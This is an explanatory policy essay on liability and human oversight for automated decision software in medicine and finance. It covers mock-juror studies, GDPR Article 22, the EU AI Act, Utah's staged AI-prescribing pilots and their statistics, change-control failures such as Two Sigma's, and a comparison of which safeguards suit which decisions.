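Insurers expect much the same in medicine. Richard Anderson, who runs the US malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that a human physician is involved somewhere in the process, "and that physician will be sued". He compared AI with electronic health records, which have caused plenty of problems but very few lawsuits against the companies that make them. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when AI caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

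A good reply to the liability sink argument is that having a named professional protects patients. Patients know whom to complain to, and the professional has a reason to check the decision because she could lose her licence. Lawton and colleagues' own account of the law partly supports this. A claim against a doctor needs less evidence than one against a software company, and the doctor's employer can usually afford to pay. Patients would be worse off if the law removed the doctor's liability without replacing it.

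When an employer pays the damages for a doctor's mistake, the patient is protected financially, but she would have the same protection without a finding against the doctor if the hospital were directly liable for its software. The threat of losing a licence improves safety only if the doctor can do something about the risk, and a doctor can't do much with twelve seconds to review a file or a label that can't be tested. The argument for holding an individual liable is strongest for a doctor who has time to examine the case and for a manager who has the power to switch the software off.

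Clinicians can be harmed psychologically as well as financially. Lawton and colleagues describe doctors who develop depression or post-traumatic stress after a patient comes to harm. They normally recover partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests.

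### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Several experiments have tested whether people blame doctors more for following AI or for ignoring it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either a standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

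Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means participants thought the decision more reasonable, so the doctor was less likely to be liable.

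| | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, repeat study | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, following it or not made little difference to their judgment. This contradicts the common prediction that fear of lawsuits will stop doctors from following AI that departs from normal practice. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the earlier study to 0.71 in the later one. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples came from different survey companies, so the drop could have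 other causes.

Experiments in radiology found a similar pattern. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in the brain bleed case, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong also reduced the blame.

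The same team then tested a change in the radiologist's routine, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In this version, the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist overruled it. Of the 142 people who read that he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% would have sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of the 140 who read that he had first examined the scan without AI.

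These were short written cases, without opposing experts or a jury's discussion, and a doctor made the decision in all of them, so they can't show how a court would treat a discharge that nobody reviewed. They do suggest that a dermatologist who wrongly agrees with the software will probably attract less blame than one who wrongly overrules it. That would give second readers an incentive to defer to the software, even though a second read is useful only if the dermatologist is willing to disagree.

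### When a score is itself the decision

Data protection law gives people rights over the decision itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

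Two organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and the other make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely prevented this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not fully explain the score, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective right to an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

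Under the ruling, a forecast of a patient's nursing-home stay might count as the decision, even if a physician signed the refusal of coverage. This could happen if a European insurer disciplined staff for departing from the forecast, as the plaintiffs allege naviHealth did. The US case depends instead on what UnitedHealth promised its members.

UK courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it. The UK rules that took effect in February 2026 allow most solely automated decisions, with safeguards, but still tightly restrict significant ones that use health data. A hospital that discharges patients by software alone would probably need their explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. It must also tell them about the decision and let them contest it.

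These rights would do little for the woman with the mole, because she received good news and had no reason to contest it until the mole grew. Someone who is refused a loan, by contrast, knows something has gone wrong and can ask a person to review the decision.

### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The deadline for stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes some uses in credit and insurance, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

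The delay also affects injured patients, although the Act itself doesn't compensate them. Under the new product liability directive, a court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the harm. Until August 2028, a patient injured by diagnostic software generally can't use a breach of the Act's high-risk duties to trigger that presumption, and has to rely on the existing rules for medical devices.

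There is also no EU law to help her prove that a hospital was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a defendant's fault to the harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act can make a missed cancer less likely, but it does not let the patient claim damages from the hospital that discharged her.

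## Oversight arrangements compared

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, so patients and customers depend first on the safeguards around the software. The table compares eight of these safeguards with the earlier cases. One of them, change control, is a fixed procedure for testing, approving and recording every change to a working system.

| Safeguard | Failure it would probably have prevented or cut short | Failure it would have missed | Main cost |
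|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Some of the cancers DERM labelled benign | Citigroup's basket, which the trader did review | A person's time on every case, and delay |
| Review of a sample | Most of Webull's 9,000 mistaken approvals | Knight's 45 minutes of unwanted orders | A few hours a month |
| Hard limit | Citigroup's basket and most of Knight's loss | A cancer labelled benign | Delay to some genuine cases |
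| Kill switch | Most of Knight's loss | A discharge letter already in the post | The service stops for everyone |
| Change control | Knight's faulty update and Quoine's password change | Barclays' filter, which worked as the bank intended | Slower updates |
| Outcome tracking | A long run of missed cancers after a bad update | The first patients affected | Following patients for a year or more |
| Appeal | Some wrong refusals of nursing-home care | A missed melanoma, because the patient doesn't know about it | Effort, mostly by the person appealing |
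| Named responsible person | Citigroup's nine years without a basket limit in London | An error that nobody could have foreseen | Little money, but some real authority |

The second column is accurate only if the safeguard works, and in several of the cases the safeguard existed but did not work. Knight had a $2 million limit that could not stop anything, someone at Quoine had switched off the alert, and some of Fidelity's reviewers had twelve seconds for each application.

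Barclays is the hardest case for most of these safeguards because the bank gained from the orders it wrongly rejected. A reviewer who wanted to find those orders could easily have done so by checking a sample. UnitedHealth has a similar conflict of interest over nursing-home care. When an organisation profits from its software's mistakes, an outsider, such as a regulator or the independent body that hears Medicare appeals, has to do some of the checking.

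A kill switch also requires a fallback. Knight could have disconnected its router and lost a morning's business. A hospital that turned DERM off would have to find dermatologists for all the patients it had been discharging by letter, and after a few years without a second read it might not have enough of them. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to leave a doubtful system running.

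### Staged release in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual move away from full human review, called a staged release. An organisation supervises its software closely at first, then less closely as good results come in. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside particular state rules for a trial, has allowed the company Nolla Health to run a twelve-month pilot in which software prescribes acne creams to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

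The table combines the company's account, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
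| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A 10% sample each month, and every side effect or case the software refers to a person | None given |

(ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state and the company agree on the version above.)

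The software supports decisions in the first stage and makes them automatically after that. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Hard limits probably do more for safety here than the stages do. The software can choose only from approved creams and gels, so it can't prescribe isotretinoin, a much riskier acne drug taken by mouth. It must also refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. If the software chooses badly within those limits, most patients will have irritated skin or acne that doesn't clear up.

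The pilot has a kill switch too. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Such review is practical for a few hundred patients but would be much harder for 50,000.

On liability, Utah did the opposite of what Robinhood did with its customers' trading agents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. Nolla must also carry insurance or be able to pay claims from its own funds. Every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, but in the third stage she may never have seen nine in ten of the prescriptions issued in her name. Unless she can change the software's rules or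 stop it, she comes close to being the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe.

The federal position is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the software is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Utah replies that its agreements don't change the agency's powers, which doesn't answer her question.

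### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check the first 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p and cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

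| Cases without a serious error | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |
| 1,500 | Above 0.2% |

Even if there are no seriously wrong prescriptions among the 100 first-stage cases, 300 in every 10,000 later patients could therefore still get one. Nobody expects that rate from acne creams, but that is because of what doctors already know about the drugs, and the 100 cases add little to that knowledge.

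A test of this size would be almost useless for a decision like DERM's. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, one in 387 cleared patients had cancer. Even if a hospital could establish for certain whether 100 of those cleared patients had cancer, it would have a 77% chance of finding no cases.

Utah's first prescribing pilot allows software from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But 250 renewals across 192 drugs average little more than one per drug, and a good record on blood pressure pills is little evidence of how the software will handle antidepressants. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs before that group can move to the second phase.

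The 3/n rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, 100 clean reviews would rule out only rates above 6%. Nolla's use of two physicians reduces this problem. If each independently missed half the errors, together they would miss a quarter, and the limit would fall to 4%. The emergency doctors left in most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, which suggests that missing half is plausible for some kinds of error.

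The 95% agreement test counts disagreements, which are more common than serious errors, so the state can learn more about them from 100 cases. A tool with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or better. The company reports that clinicians already agree with over 96% of the software's recommendations. A better comparison is how often physicians agree with each other, which the state has examined in the Doctronic pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, and that most of the disagreements carried mild risk. That is encouraging, although two physicians and a program working from the same incomplete record can all make the same mistake.

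In the third stage, finding a rare fault takes time. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). After six months, the chance of having found none would fall to about 4%, but by then 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The rule that a physician looks at every side effect should reveal some of these cases sooner.

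### Changes after approval

These figures apply to the version of the software that the physicians tested. If the company updates it in the fourth month, the count should start again, at least for anything the update could affect.

Two Sigma, a US investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, lost control of some of the models that decide what its funds buy and sell. The SEC found that one of the researchers who build these models had changed the settings of some that were already trading, without authorisation. The models then made investments they would not otherwise have made, and some funds did worse as a result. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that when the firm discovered this, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm dismissed him in 2024, and he was later indicted for fraud and money laundering.

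He didn't need much ingenuity. Employees had noticed the weakness years before, and the SEC alleged that the firm waited four years to fix it (Bloomberg Law, *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges*, 2025). In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties for this and for breaching a rule that protects whistleblowers, without admitting or denying the findings. It had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, so its investors, unlike Barclays' clients, didn't have to sue.

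Reviewing individual trades would probably not have exposed the researcher, since a trade from an altered model looks much like any other. A simple automatic check would have had a much better chance if it compared every live model's settings with the approved ones each night and reported any difference to someone outside the research team. The same comparison across Knight's eight servers would have shown that one was running old code.

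The FCA's 2025 review of ten UK trading firms found several good examples of change control. Most firms kept a full list of their algorithms, and the best lists recorded each algorithm's purpose, its owner and who could run it. Most also clearly defined a material change, meaning one large enough to need fresh approval. Some firms checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which is sensible because staff in a hurry have a reason to avoid the approval process. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, much as Utah starts with 100 patients.

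Some firms, however, did not test their algorithms under a wide enough range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' own tests, and some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed. Many hospitals are probably in the same position with the diagnostic software they buy. The FCA then required two of the trading firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will put something right, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

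### The Senior Managers regime and hospitals

At some of the ten firms, a senior manager had to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. In UK finance, "senior manager" is a legal term for someone who holds one of a firm's most important posts and whom a regulator must approve. The Senior Managers regime began with banks and the largest investment firms in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps for someone in that post.

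Regulators have used this power after a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready.

The regime addresses the problem of many hands by naming in advance the manager who is responsible. Unlike the trader who clicks through a warning or the reviewer with a quota, this manager has the power to prevent the failure. Being named also gives the manager a reason to look for missing controls, but they may still not find them. The regime already applied to Citigroup's London company during most of the nine years in which the firm had no hard limit on baskets, and the two regulators' notices over the $444 billion error penalised only the firm.

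English hospitals have parts of such a system. Directors must pass a "fit and proper person" test. NHS safety standards also require a hospital that introduces clinical software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the assessment of the software's risks. This officer is the nearest equivalent to a senior manager responsible for an algorithm. But no regulator approves the appointment beforehand, and the officer may not have the authority to overrule an executive who wants to shorten a waiting list. Many of the managers who decide how much checking to pay for are unlicensed, so they cannot be struck off for serious failings as a doctor can. In 2025 the UK government announced plans to bar senior NHS managers for serious misconduct, but a poor decision about software would rarely meet that standard.

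A hospital could act before any law requires it to by publishing the name of the executive who answers for DERM, sending that person the results of every sample check, and giving them the power to bring back the second read without asking the finance department.

### The disagreement over human review

Utah's doctors and officials have argued about how much review a prescription needs. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The board called for the state to suspend the pilot at once, arguing that software would be authorising refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every refill. That was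 a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which no physician reviews the refill first. The board has since set up a working group that meets the state's AI office regularly, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that companies are setting their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study the results after launch. He would prefer a national system that licenses medical AI somewhat as states license doctors, with tests of competence before it treats anyone and monitoring afterwards. Utah's answer is that companies can propose benchmarks but the state has to approve them. National standards would make products easier to compare, but they would not replace staged release,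 because some errors appear only with real patients, as Bressman's doubts about exam-style tests imply.

People in finance are more likely to argue that reviewing each decision is the wrong aim. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body, argues that once software trades by itself, the design of the system is the decision that matters. It therefore recommends that senior people decide the firm's limits and that the firm ask how often the software runs close to them. The piece describes a portfolio that slowly builds up too much of one risk although no single trade breaks a limit. Someone approving those trades one at a time might well have passed them all. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms have made similar points to the Bank of England. Breeden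 has similar doubts.

The piece overstates its case when it cites the FCA's review as evidence of persistent weaknesses across the industry. The FCA reviewed ten firms and concluded that most understood their obligations well. But the piece's warning about "governance drift", in which firms widen a limit in a crisis and never narrow it, is well founded. Citigroup did this with its 5% control in March 2020.

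Much of the disagreement comes from what each side is trying to protect. An investor owns a share of thousands of trades, so gains on some offset losses on others, and money can usually make up for the rest. Other patients' correct letters don't help a patient with one mole if her own letter is wrong, and a better limit next year comes too late for her. That is a strong reason for a person to review her case, but only if that person is likely to see what the software missed.

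### Which decisions suit which safeguard

Four features of a decision do most to settle how much human review it needs.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Does an error show? | Can the person appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a skin referral | Days | Partly, with an early recall | Often not for months | Yes, but she has no reason to |
| Ending paid nursing-home care | Days | The money, but not the lost therapy | Yes, to the patient | Yes, but few do |
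| Approving an options customer | Hours or days | The approval, but not the losses | Usually only after losses | She wanted the approval |
| Sending a share order | Milliseconds | Rarely | Within minutes, if someone is watching | Hardly ever |
| Prescribing an acne cream | Days | Usually | Usually within weeks | She can message a physician |

Share orders execute too quickly for a person to review each one, so the firm has to rely on hard limits, change control and a kill switch. There is time to review the other decisions in the table, so the organisation has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

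The risk of irreversible harm is the best reason to review a decision before it takes effect. Utah's AI office applies a version of this rule when it chooses what to test. It wants more evidence when a wrong answer would cause harm that is more serious or harder to undo. By this rule, reviewers should carefully check a decision to stop someone's therapy beforehand, but they can check a decision about an acne cream the following week.

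Appeals help mainly with refusals. When the software wrongly gives people what they hoped for, such as a clean bill of health or permission to trade options, the organisation has to look for the errors itself, by checking samples of decisions and tracking what happens to people later.

Skin referrals are therefore good candidates for human review, because there is time for it, a missed melanoma may be irreversible, and the patient can't see the error. The main argument against is cost, which a hospital could reduce by checking only selected cases. In the example of 10,000 referrals, a second read of all 6,974 cleared patients would cost about £119,000 at £17 each. Reading only the 10% closest to one of DERM's thresholds would cost about £12,000, but it would miss any cancer that DERM had confidently labelled benign, so the hospital would also need to check some of the remaining cases at random.
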